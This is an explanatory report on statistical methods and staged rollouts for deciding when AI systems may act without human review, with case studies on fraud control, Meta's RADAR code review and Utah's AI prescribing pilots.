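If the system automates 62.1% of answers at 95% accuracy and reviewers handle the rest at 90% accuracy, the combined accuracy is 93.1%. Reviewer accuracy (h) should be measured on cases below the threshold, because these are usually harder than average. When nobody has measured it, Chatrath and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system would still qualify.

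### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold chosen from a curve tends to look better than it is, because it is judged on the same data used to choose it. Alves and Vermeersch used one of their weaker scores to select a threshold for 97% accuracy. In one check on held-out answers, it gave only 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%. Their main classifier did meet its targets on held-out answers.

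Suppose an organisation has a risk limit of 2% and is considering four thresholds. Each row below includes the audited cases from the rows above it.

| Automate scores above | Audited cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 1 | 0.33% | 0.017 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 5 | 0.83% | 0.019 |
| 0.90 | 900 | 12 | 1.33% | 0.089 |
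| 0.85 | 1,300 | 16 | 1.23% | 0.024 |

All four observed rates are below 2%, so a manager who looked only at these rates would choose 0.85. Several statistical methods replace that judgement with a rule whose chance of failure is known.

#### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give each case a loss between 0 and 1. Here the loss can be 1 for an automated decision that is wrong and 0 for anything else. The method picks the loosest threshold at which

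(total loss among the n audited cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ risk limit

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. With 1,000 audited cases and a limit of 2%, the threshold may let through at most 19 automated errors, since (19 + 1)/1,001 is just under 2%. The expected loss on the next case is then at most 2%, however good or bad the model is.

This guarantee depends on two assumptions. First, the audited cases and the next case must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Drift breaks this assumption. Second, making the threshold stricter must never increase the loss on any case.

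The guarantee applies to the average over all the audit samples the organisation might have drawn, so a particular sample can give a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied conformal risk control to finding tumours in images, with a limit of 10% on the share of tumour pixels missed. The average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits were above 10%. An organisation that sets its threshold once may want a stronger guarantee.

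The assumption about stricter thresholds holds for automated errors as a share of all cases, because raising the threshold can only remove errors. It fails for errors as a share of automated cases, the rate a risk limit normally applies to, because raising the threshold also reduces the number of automated cases. In the table, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 increases this observed rate from 1.23% to 1.33%.

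Without this assumption, the error rate under conformal risk control can in theory exceed the limit by almost any amount, though in practice the excess may be small. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the excess depends on how much the result changes when one case is added to or removed from the audit sample. In an image-classification test with 1,000 audited cases and a 10% error limit, Angelopoulos estimated that the limit needed to be tightened by about 0.6 percentage points. That is a minor adjustment to a 10% limit, but it would take up nearly a third of a 2% limit.

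#### Testing each threshold

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that doesn't require the error rate to fall as the threshold rises. For each candidate threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, and it certifies the threshold only if the audit found too few errors for that hypothesis to be plausible. The last column of the table gives the probability needed for this test.

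Testing four thresholds gives four chances of a false pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance by the number of tests. Each threshold then needs a p-value below 0.0125, and all four fail.

Fixed-sequence testing is less wasteful when some thresholds are more likely to pass than others. The organisation sets the order of the tests before looking at the audit results, usually from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%. In the example, 0.99 and 0.95 pass and 0.90 fails, so the organisation can't certify 0.85, even though it would have passed on its own.

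With 95% confidence, every threshold certified this way meets the limit, so the organisation can use whichever one automates the most cases. This guarantee is stronger than that of conformal risk control, but the method automated fewer cases in Angelopoulos's image test.

#### Cases that aren't independent

The binomial probabilities in the table assume that audited cases are independent. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* that a certificate can fail badly when cases are not independent. They used a language model to judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites. One dataset contained 512 attempts at only 32 tasks. Attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together, so the 512 attempts carried about as much information as 39 independent ones.

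A standard certificate permitted 98% automation with an error limit of 20%. When the researchers resampled whole tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of the resamples, although the certificate was meant to keep that share to 5%. Keeping only one attempt per task would have made the cases independent but left too few to certify anything. The researchers instead tested each threshold on resampled tasks. This method worked well in simulations, but its guarantee is only approximate when there are few tasks.

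### Why the threshold has to stay fixed after the test

Chatrath and colleagues divide their cases into two sets, choose the threshold on the first, and freeze it before looking at the results on the second. If the lower confidence bound on accuracy doesn't reach the target, the system doesn't qualify to act alone, and any change to the rule requires new test cases. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, likewise holds that a system isn't fit to act alone if no threshold meets the error limit within the available review capacity. The organisation mustn't loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors.

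The 5% chance of a false pass applies to a single planned test. A system just above its limit would have up to a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests (1 − 0.95⁵). A team that expects to try again therefore has to divide the 5% among its attempts, as well as use new cases for each one.

Tightening the threshold after a bad result is safer in practice because it sends more cases to people. But the error rate among the remaining automated cases could be higher, so the stricter threshold has its own guarantee only if it also passed a planned test.

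Ordinary tests also require the organisation to fix its confidence level in advance. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) studies tests based on e-values, a different measure of evidence. With these tests, the organisation can choose the confidence level after seeing the data, but this doesn't allow it to raise the risk limit.

### Deng's rule for evidence that gets old

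All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the audited ones. In fraud control this is doubtful, because labels arrive late and criminals change their methods. Deng adds an explicit penalty for the age of the evidence. A high score means fraud is likely, so the system approves payments with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to analysts. The procedure in each period, such as a day, is as follows.

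1. Before seeing any audit errors, the organisation fixes up to 40 candidate thresholds for approval and 40 for blocking, a risk limit for each action and an allowance for drift.
2. Software selects a random share of all payments for audit, whatever action they would receive.
3. An audit enters the calculation only after its label has arrived.
4. For each candidate, the software calculates an upper bound on the error rate from audits in a time window that nobody chose by looking at the errors.
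5. The software adds the drift allowance to the upper bound and authorises the candidate only if the sum is within the risk limit.
6. The system uses the authorised thresholds that automate the most. If no candidate passes for an action, the system can't take that action alone. If the approval and blocking regions overlap, it stops blocking automatically.
7. Analysts decide all remaining payments.

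The test in step 5 is

upper bound + (L × average age of the audits) ≤ risk limit

where L is the fastest rise in the error rate that the organisation is willing to assume per period. If L is 0.05 percentage points a day and the audits are 10 days old on average, the allowance is 0.5 points. With a 2% limit, the upper bound then has to be 1.5% or lower.

A longer time window includes more audits, which lowers the upper bound, but it also includes older evidence. Suppose 100 audits a day find no errors, labels take three days to arrive, and L is 0.05 points a day.

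| Days of audits in the window | Upper bound | Average age | Drift allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99% | 4 days | 0.20% | 1.19% |
| 10 | 0.30% | 7.5 days | 0.38% | 0.67% |
| 30 | 0.10% | 17.5 days | 0.88% | 0.97% |

The best window here is about 11 days. A window with three times as much evidence gives a worse result, because the oldest audits increase the allowance by more than they lower the bound.

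#### How many audits a candidate needs

If the audits find no errors, the number required for one candidate at 95% confidence is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − (risk limit − drift allowance)),

rounded up. With a 2% limit and no allowance, this is log(0.05) / log(0.98), or 149 audits. If the organisation reserves half the limit for drift, only 1% remains for the upper bound, and it needs 299. Reserving three quarters of the limit raises the number to 598. If the allowance equals or exceeds the limit, no number of audits is enough.

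These numbers apply to a single candidate threshold tested once. Deng divides the 5% chance of a false authorisation among all candidate thresholds, both actions and every future period. With 40 candidates per action, each candidate would need 390 error-free audits in the first period and 727 in the thirtieth, even with no allowance for drift.

### Why past audits can't certify current risk by themselves

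An organisation can't avoid choosing L by collecting more audits. Deng imagines two worlds that share all of today's data, but the decisions with unknown outcomes are all right in one and all wrong in the other. Any rule based on that data would automate the same payments in both worlds, so a certificate that the error rate is below 2% would be false in one of them. A million more past audits would make no difference, because they would also be identical in both worlds.

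Two worlds with current error rates of 1% and 3% would rule out a 2% certificate in the same way, so the argument doesn't depend on the far-fetched case in which every automated decision is wrong. Any certificate needs an assumption about change, and L is a simple form of it.

Monitoring the scores can't establish L, because fraudsters may change their methods without changing how their payments score. Deng also tried to derive L from earlier audits, but these were so sparse that the typical upper limit on the rise in fraud between periods was 8 to 16 times the entire risk limit, which would rule out automation. Somebody therefore has to set L by judgement and defend it, mainly with evidence from past incidents and knowledge of the business.

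### A decision record

Deng tested the framework on three public datasets: online payments, European card transactions and bitcoin transfers. The published example covers the first test day of the online payments data. It used a 10% audit rate, a three-day label delay and a drift allowance of zero.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Approve scores up to 0.0373 |
| Audits with known outcomes | 6,643, on average 15.2 days old |
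| Errors among them | 85 (1.28%) |
| Upper bound plus drift allowance | 1.906% + 0% |
| Risk limit | 2% |
| Payments that day | 3,267 |
| Approved automatically | 2,777 |
| Sent to analysts | 490 |
| Automatic approvals also audited | 308 |
| Total reviews | 798 (24.4%) |

The sum is below 2%, so the system may approve these payments alone. No blocking threshold passed, so the system is not allowed to block any payments alone. An ordinary 95% upper bound for 85 errors in 6,643 audits would be about 1.5%. Deng's bound is higher mainly because the certificate covers many candidates and periods at once.

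Of the 2,777 automatic approvals that day, 41 (1.48%) later turned out to be fraudulent. This was within the rule's limit, but nobody had this figure when making the decision.

The result also depends heavily on assuming no drift. The upper bound is only 0.094 percentage points below the limit. Spread over an average age of 15.2 days, that margin allows a rise of about 0.006 points a day. With a larger allowance for drift, the system would have had to reject this threshold and look for a stricter one. An organisation can calculate this margin and consider whether drift this slow is plausible. The allowance no longer protects the organisation if it simply adopts the largest one that permits automation.

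### Audits as part of the workload

Auditing automated decisions uses some of the reviewer time that automation is meant to save. Deng found that, with a three-day label delay, the total review load for online payments fell and then rose as the audit rate increased. The total loads below are as published, and the split is calculated from the audit rates.

| Audit rate | Total review load | Payments that analysts decide | Audits of automatic decisions |
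|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 29.5% | 11.9% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 37.6% | 10.9% | 26.7% |

At a 5% audit rate, the audits provide too little evidence to authorise some safe thresholds, so analysts decide more payments. Raising the rate from 5% to 10% adds 4.7 points of auditing and removes 8.5 points of ordinary review, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds 9.1 points of auditing and removes only 2.8 points of ordinary review. The best rate was higher on the other two datasets, at 20% when labels arrived immediately, so 10% isn't a general recommendation.

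A team that can handle the average review load can still have too much work on some days. Analysts reviewed 46% of card transactions on average, but in at least 5% of the simulated periods they had to review everything because no threshold had enough evidence. A team able to review half of all transactions would have had too much work in 41% of periods. Label delay makes this worse, since audits take time immediately but provide evidence only later. With 10% of card transactions audited, the system could take some automatic action in 25.4% of periods if labels arrived immediately, but in 2.9% if they took seven hours.

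A fixed threshold chosen from earlier data did better on some of these measures. It automated 88.6% of card transactions, compared with 67.4% under Deng's rule without a drift allowance, and stayed well within the fraud limit. But with a fixed threshold, the system can keep acting alone even when the evidence becomes too old or too weak.

### What happens when the drift assumption is wrong

Even small allowances sharply reduced automation in the online payments, where the limit on fraud among automatic approvals was 2%.

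| Assumed rise in the error rate per day | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| 0.01 percentage points | 71.1% |
| 0.02 percentage points | 53.0% |
| 0.05 percentage points | 5.4% |
| 0.10 percentage points | 0% |

This gives managers a strong incentive to assume too little drift. Deng simulated the consequences for a system whose current error rate was 5% above its limit, for example 2.1% when the limit is 2%. The table gives the highest rate of false authorisation across the simulated conditions.

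| Assumed drift compared with actual drift | Unsafe system authorised |
|---|---|
| None | 99.96% |
| Half | 60.6% |
| Correct | 4.1% |
| One and a half times | 0.045% |

When the organisation assumed no drift, the old audits looked good and the rule almost always approved the unsafe system. Assuming too much drift was cautious, but it reduced the chance of authorising a safe system from 29.5% (with the correct allowance) to 1.2%.

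An organisation can control the size of the possible harm more easily than its frequency. If the error rate rises 0.02 points a day faster than the organisation assumed and its audits are 15 days old, the guaranteed limit is 2.3% instead of 2%. More recent audits therefore reduce both the allowance and the damage from a wrong assumption.

#### The failed stress test

Deng also wrote down a test before examining a fourth dataset, which contained synthetic bank account applications. Automation was supposed to fall to zero in all ten runs as the drift allowance rose to 10% of the risk limit per month. It stayed at 99.2%, so all ten runs failed the test.

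The calculation was correct. The evidence in this dataset was so recent, and its upper bounds so far below the limit, that the bounds stayed within the limit even after adding the largest allowance for drift. Automation would have stopped only once drift reached between 71% and 91% of the limit. The failure therefore counts against using one level of drift to switch off automation everywhere. It shows that the rule's designer misjudged when the rule would stop automation, not that the rule allowed unsafe decisions.

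#### Simulated audits

No analyst took part in these experiments. The public datasets already contained a label for every transaction used, and a program selected some transactions as "audits" and hid their labels until the chosen delay had passed. Real auditors would make mistakes, and a backlog might delay their results further. They would also have to judge blocked payments, which have no outcome to check.

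The guarantee applies to the underlying risk, so the actual share of errors can exceed the limit in a given period by chance. For the bitcoin transfers, this happened in about a fifth of the periods in which the system approved or blocked transfers automatically. Earlier stages of the research also drew on these datasets, so the results are better evidence that the calculations work than that a bank would achieve the same automation rates.

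### Who sets the limit

Deng assigns the risk limits, the confidence level and the drift allowance to the people responsible for risk. The operations team supplies the candidate thresholds, audit rate, label delay and review capacity. This division makes sense because a team under pressure to automate has a reason to prefer a loose limit. When Deng applied a limit of 0.1% to all three datasets, the automation rate was 67.4% for card transactions, 3.4% for bitcoin transfers and zero for online payments. With a limit of 2%, the rates for bitcoin transfers and online payments had both been above 80%.

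Lonkar wants business managers, internal control staff and risk owners to define together how harmful each error is. He also wants separate limits for critical items. Software that reads invoices can have excellent average accuracy and still regularly drop minus signs, so correctly read addresses should never offset wrong amounts.

The people who set a limit should know how much harm it allows. A 2% limit on fraud among 100,000 automatic approvals a month permits 2,000 fraudulent payments, or €100,000 in losses if each one loses €50. The limit may also need to measure fraud by value instead of by number of payments. Among the automatically approved card transactions, fraud's share of the total value was about three times its share of the number of transactions.

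### An absolute limit or "no worse than people"

Some organisations would rather require the system to make no more errors than the reviewers it replaces. Lonkar's comparison of the expected costs shows when this is sensible. If reviewers leave a share r of cases wrong, a review costs c and an error costs L (here an amount of money, not drift), then automating a case is at least as good as reviewing it when

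probability that the system is right ≥ 1 − r − c/L

Suppose reviewers get 2% of cases wrong and each review costs €4.

| Cost of an error | Automate when the system's chance of being right is at least |
|---|---|
| €100 | 94.0% |
| €500 | 97.2% |
| €50,000 | 98.0% |

When errors are expensive, the cost of review hardly matters, so the system has to be as accurate as the reviewers, who are right 98% of the time. When errors are cheap, the rule allows a less accurate system, because reviewing every case costs more than it saves. Requiring the system to be no worse than people is therefore stricter than necessary for labelling support tickets and roughly right for large payments, provided that people do the job well.

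Comparing the system with human reviewers sets a very low standard when the reviewers do the job badly. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a classifier that missed half of them would still have done far better. An absolute limit on the error rate avoids this problem but can be too strict. If reviewers get 4% of cases wrong and the system gets 2.5% wrong, a 2% limit leaves the decisions with the reviewers, even though they make more errors.

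An organisation could use the comparison for ordinary errors and add an absolute limit for severe ones, such as deleting customer data. If neither people nor software can meet that limit, the organisation may need to change the task, for example by making deletions reversible, before deciding which of them should do it.

Comparing the system's error rate with people's also takes many more audits than checking it against a fixed limit. If the system's true error rate is 1%, about 1,000 independent audits give roughly an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below a limit of 2%. If people's error rate is also 1%, showing that the system's rate is at most a fifth higher than theirs, with the same confidence and chance of success, would take about 31,000 audits of the system's decisions and another 31,000 of people's decisions on comparable cases.

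## Extending autonomy in stages

Showing that software makes no more errors than its reviewers can take tens of thousands of audits. Most organisations don't have that much evidence before the software starts work, so they usually gather it by extending autonomy in stages. The software first runs in the background while staff make the decisions, then acts with their approval. Later it acts alone and people review every decision afterwards, and finally they review only a sample.

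| Stage | When the software's decision takes effect | What the organisation can begin to measure | What it still can't measure well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Never | Disagreements with staff on live cases | Consequences of the software's decisions |
| Prior approval | After a person approves it | Technical failures and reviewers' refusals | Errors that reviewers approve |
| Full later review | At once | Outcomes when no reviewer intervenes first | Rare errors |
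| Sampled later review | At once | Error rates over long periods | Errors in small groups of cases |

### What each stage can reveal

In silent running, the software receives the same live cases as the staff and records a decision that nobody acts on. This can expose problems that don't appear in a test set, as when Google's mammography AI turned out to need a new threshold.

Silent running also makes comparing software with people much less work. If a decision has only two possible outcomes, the software and the person are both right or both wrong whenever they agree, so the difference between their error rates depends only on the cases where they disagree. If they disagree on 200 of 10,000 cases, and adjudicators find the software wrong in 120 and the person wrong in 80, the software's error rate is 0.4 percentage points higher.

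With separate samples, showing that the software's error rate was at most 0.2 percentage points above a human rate of 1% took about 31,000 audits each of software and human decisions. Silent running would need about as many cases, but if people and software make errors independently, they would disagree on only about 600 of them. Adjudicators could skip most of the rest, but they should still check some for errors that people and software share.

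An automated system that disagrees with a person isn't necessarily wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025 despite its title, includes a proposal from Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. The proposal cites a study, co-written by Doctronic's founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and experts who examined the mismatches rated the AI's performance as better in 36.1%. Counting every mismatch as an AI error would therefore have overstated its error rate. But the study covered diagnosis and treatment plans, so it couldn't replace running the AI silently on prescription renewals.

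During silent running, only the person's decision takes effect, so nobody finds out what the software's decision would have led to. This is a bigger problem for software that works in steps. If a coding assistant's first command never runs, the assistant has no result on which to base its second.

Prior approval tests the whole process, including whether an approved prescription reaches the pharmacy. It tests judgement less well because of automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to defer to a system's recommendation. An organisation can measure this bias by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

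When people review every decision only after it takes effect, mistakes can reach customers or patients before anyone notices them. The number at risk depends on how quickly people review. If software makes 50 decisions a day and reviewers are a week behind, 350 unreviewed decisions are already in effect. Pausing the software when the backlog reaches a set limit prevents a shortage of reviewers from becoming a safety problem.

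Reviewing a sample takes less work than reviewing every case, but a fixed percentage can produce very little evidence when there are few cases. If software handles 1,000 cases a month and people check 5% to 10% of them, a month in which they find no errors puts an upper bound of about 3% to 6% on the error rate. At 100,000 cases a month, with the same percentages checked, the bound would be 0.03% to 0.06%.

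### How Meta's RADAR grants autonomy

Code changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share that people reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). RADAR reviews changes and can add some of them to the company's shared code without human approval.

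Most changes written by AI tools have to pass three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by American financial-reporting law, changes that require additional review and changes from tools that Meta hasn't vetted.
2. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause harm, chiefly a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service.
3. A language model reads the code and looks for safe signs, such as the removal of unused code, and risky ones, such as a probable bug. It can accept a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no risky sign.

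A change that fails any check goes to a human reviewer. One that passes all three takes effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

The permitted risk score depends on the source of the change. A "runbook" in the table is a set of instructions for a recurring job that Meta's AI coding agent, RACER, carries out.

| Source of the change | Changes that can pass the risk check | Further conditions |
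|---|---|---|
| Tool that applies fixed rewriting rules | All (no risk check) | People approve the tool itself, and no model reviews each change |
| AI rewriting tool | Safest 20% | People approve the tool's configuration |
| Runbook, by default | Safest 20% | Clean 60-day record and a daily cap |
| Runbook with a strong safety record | Safest 50% | Clean 60-day record and a cap of up to 2,000 changes a day |
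| Human author | Safest 5% | Suitable role or experience, an on-call team and acceptable results from automated tests |

These are default or typical thresholds, and each part of Meta can set its own. One part uses such a loose threshold for AI tools that it relies almost entirely on the language model's review.

RADAR handles changes written by people at two levels of autonomy. A change that passes the checks can land immediately, and a person reviews it later. If the change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review.

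A runbook qualifies only if it has landed a minimum number of changes, its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and people rarely undid or rejected them. The minimum matters because 60 days without incidents is stronger evidence when more changes have landed. At 10 changes a day, a runbook lands 600 in that time, so having no incidents puts an upper bound of about 0.5% on the incident rate. At 2,000 a day, it lands 120,000, and the bound is about 1 in 40,000.

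The rule is also much harder for busy runbooks to satisfy. If one change in 50,000 causes an incident, a runbook at the higher volume has a 91% chance of at least one incident in 60 days, compared with about 1% at the lower volume. A limit on the incident rate, with a separate rule for severe incidents, would treat busy and quiet runbooks more evenly.

Meta can pause automation for any use that causes an incident, and it permanently blocks some runbooks. An incident disqualifies any other runbook for 60 days. A runbook that returns to human review can build a new record while people catch its mistakes. However, a clean record under human review depends on both the runbook and its reviewers. The rejection rate helps separate the two because it includes faults that reviewers stopped before they could cause an incident.

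### RADAR's safety record

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. The selection of changes for RADAR to review can explain these differences, which are too large to be due to chance.

The risk model alone could account for much of the gap. In an example in the paper, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes then contain the remaining 40%, and their incident rate is

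(0.40 / 0.90) / (0.60 / 0.10) ≈ 0.074

times that of the riskiest tenth, or about one thirteenth. Merely sorting changes by risk would produce this difference, even if every change received identical review. If 98% of incidents came from the riskier half of all changes, the safer half would have about a fiftieth of the riskier half's incident rate. RADAR also excludes several kinds of sensitive code, which makes the two groups even less alike.

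The paper acknowledges that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted during the rollout. It also notes that engineers can fix a fault without recording an incident, that they sometimes revert changes as a precaution, and that it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused a failure. Domain experts reviewed every incident and apparently concluded that human reviewers wouldn't have caught any of them. They made that judgement in hindsight, so a blind test of reviewers on similar faults would be more convincing.

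Another problem is that the rates are shares of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't land. If every reverted change was one that RADAR had landed, the revert rate among its landed changes would be 1.6 times the reported rate, or slightly over half the rate for other changes rather than a third.

A fairer test would take changes that pass all of RADAR's checks and randomly send some to human reviewers anyway. Like the trial of auto mode suggested earlier, it would need about 470,000 cases in each group to detect a halving of a 1-in-10,000 rate. That would take at least 38 days at RADAR's peak of 25,000 reviews a day. Meta could also compare changes just inside the risk threshold with those just outside it, since their predicted risks are nearly equal but only the first group can land without human review.

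#### Moving from the 25th to the 50th percentile

During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so the safest half of changes could pass that check instead of the safest quarter. RADAR's approval rate over the most recent seven days was 60.31%. Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser threshold increased automation "without degrading safety", but they don't give the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates for before and after the change. They caution that Meta may have changed other parts of the system around the same time.

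The safety figures combine all 535,000 changes, which could hide a large increase in risk. In the invented figures below, other changes at the company cause one incident per 1,000 changes.

| Period | Changes reviewed | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threshold changed | 400,000 | 4 | 1 in 100,000 |
| After the threshold changed | 135,000 | 7 | about 1 in 19,000 |
| Combined | 535,000 | 11 | about 1 in 49,000 |

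The incident rate rises fivefold, but the combined rate is still about a fiftieth of the rate for other changes. Meta would need to report outcomes separately for the newly eligible changes, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles, to show whether the looser threshold was safe.

RADAR's record is good evidence that a large company can automate the review of many code changes, and reasonable evidence that the changes RADAR selects cause few incidents compared with Meta's other code. It doesn't establish that RADAR reviews code better than people do, or that the next quarter of changes would be equally safe.

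### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI products that state law might otherwise prohibit. Its prescribing pilots use the same kind of stages as RADAR, but with hundreds of cases instead of hundreds of thousands.

In October 2026, Utah approved a Nolla Health pilot that allows an AI to issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

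Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026 and covers renewals of 191 common drugs. Under its agreement, a physician reviews each renewal before it is issued for the first 250 patients and after it is issued for the next 1,000. Physicians then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The table applies the rule of three, and its exact version for one error, to these review stages. It assumes that each patient has one decision and that reviewers notice every error.

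| Patients reviewed | Point in the pilot | 95% upper bound with no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, end of prior approval | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 250 | Doctronic, end of prior approval | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 500 | Nolla, end of full later review | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic, end of full later review | 0.24% | 0.38% |

A perfect result for Nolla's first 100 patients would therefore be compatible with one wrong prescription in 33. A system with a true error rate of 1% would have a 37% chance of producing that result. The bound for 500 patients also assumes that the AI doesn't change between the two stages. If Nolla updated it after the 100th patient, only the next 400 would provide direct evidence about the new version, and the bound would be about 0.75%.

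These numbers may be large enough to detect errors that cause mild skin irritation, but they are far too small to detect rare, serious harm. If one prescription in 10,000 caused such harm, there would be a 95% chance that none of the first 500 patients experienced it. Limiting the AI to a short list of skin treatments probably does more to prevent serious harm than reviewing those 500 cases.

#### Doctronic's first results

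In May, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

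A second physician examined those disputed cases. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate. This procedure could only raise the approval figure, because nobody gave a second opinion on renewals that the first physician had approved. If the second physician would also have questioned 9% of all recommended renewals, both physicians would have approved only about 85%:

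- First physician wanted more information: 9%, including 3% where the second agreed
- Only the second would have wanted more information: 9% − 3% = 6%
- Both would have approved: 100% − 9% − 6% = 85%

The true approval rate depends on which physician's standard is correct, so the state needs a written definition of a wrong renewal before it can calculate an error rate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and describes the risk in the disputed cases as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers had found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

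The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might have approved a renewal without knowing about a new symptom the AI had failed to ask about. Independent clinicians could find such omissions by interviewing a random sample of patients. The state has begun an independent review.

Physicians called 31% of the AI's escalations, or about 9% of all cases, overly cautious. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. In its data sheet, as quoted by ACDIS, the state welcomed overcaution in a new system and said "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. Patience is sensible because a version tuned to approve more renewals may also wrongly approve more of them, and reviews of the old version wouldn't measure that.

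#### Moving between phases

Doctronic's agreement names several benchmarks, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists request a human review. It doesn't set a required level for any of them, and it defines the phases by number of patients. Under these terms, the AI could start acting without prior approval at its 251st patient even if physicians had often disagreed with it. The state could prevent this by requiring changes or ending the agreement, which it can do at any time, but it has no published standard for deciding when to step in.

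Public accounts of the phases also differ. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes prior review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The drug list has at least nine classes, which would mean at least 2,250 reviews. The agreement requires 250 patients in total, an average of between one and two per drug. Finding no errors among those patients would provide almost no evidence about any particular drug, and the list includes both vitamin D and blood thinners.

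Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as checking 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires review of every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. If each patient had one renewal and the reviews found no errors, the upper bound on that phase's error rate would be 0.3% with full review and 3% with a 10% sample. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* matches the agreement on both phases. An organisation that amends its stages should publish the new terms, because outsiders can't otherwise interpret the results.

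The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that officials hadn't consulted it and that every refill needs a clinical reassessment. It warned that patients could otherwise remain on outdated treatment for months or years. A few months of agreement between the AI and physicians can't rule out harm that develops that slowly. The board called for the pilot to be suspended, but the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined because physicians were still reviewing every refill. That reason was sound while physicians had to approve each refill first, but it no longer applies once the next phase begins.

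Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, criticises staged pilots because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Sampled review does little for a patient whose case isn't in the sample. It can be justified only by a low error rate in earlier stages, which is why those stages need pass marks. In August, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase. By October, Utah had approved three more pilots that could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

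### What a stage gate should state in advance

A stage gate is the set of conditions that software must meet before it receives more autonomy. The organisation should write these conditions before the stage begins, when nobody knows which choice would let the software pass. An example for software that prescribes skin treatments might look like this:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | One software version, five named creams, adult patients |
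| Number of cases | 773 consecutive patients, all with completed reviews |
| Permitted errors | At most three minor errors and no severe ones |
| Who decides | A clinical safety committee that doesn't report to the product team |
| What sends the software back a stage | Any severe error, or two minor errors in a block of 100 patients |

The number of cases needed depends on the risk limit. With a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, the software could pass with no errors in 299 cases, one error in 473, two in 628 or three in 773. Software with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail the 299-case plan 26% of the time, but the 773-case plan less than 1% of the time.

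Requiring completed reviews prevents the organisation from passing the software while difficult cases still await a verdict. A pass for five creams is no evidence about a sixth. RADAR applies the same principle by judging each runbook on its own record. New drugs or a new software version should start at an earlier stage, although a small change might need fewer cases if tests show that most decisions stay the same.

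The company that employs the reviewers shouldn't be the only judge of whether their results justify ending human review, particularly if it sells the software. Whoever makes that decision should have the power to refuse. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires all parties to sign any amendment to the company's safety protocol. It also lets Nolla share anonymised patient data with state-vetted outside auditors, so the state doesn't have to rely on the company's own analysis.

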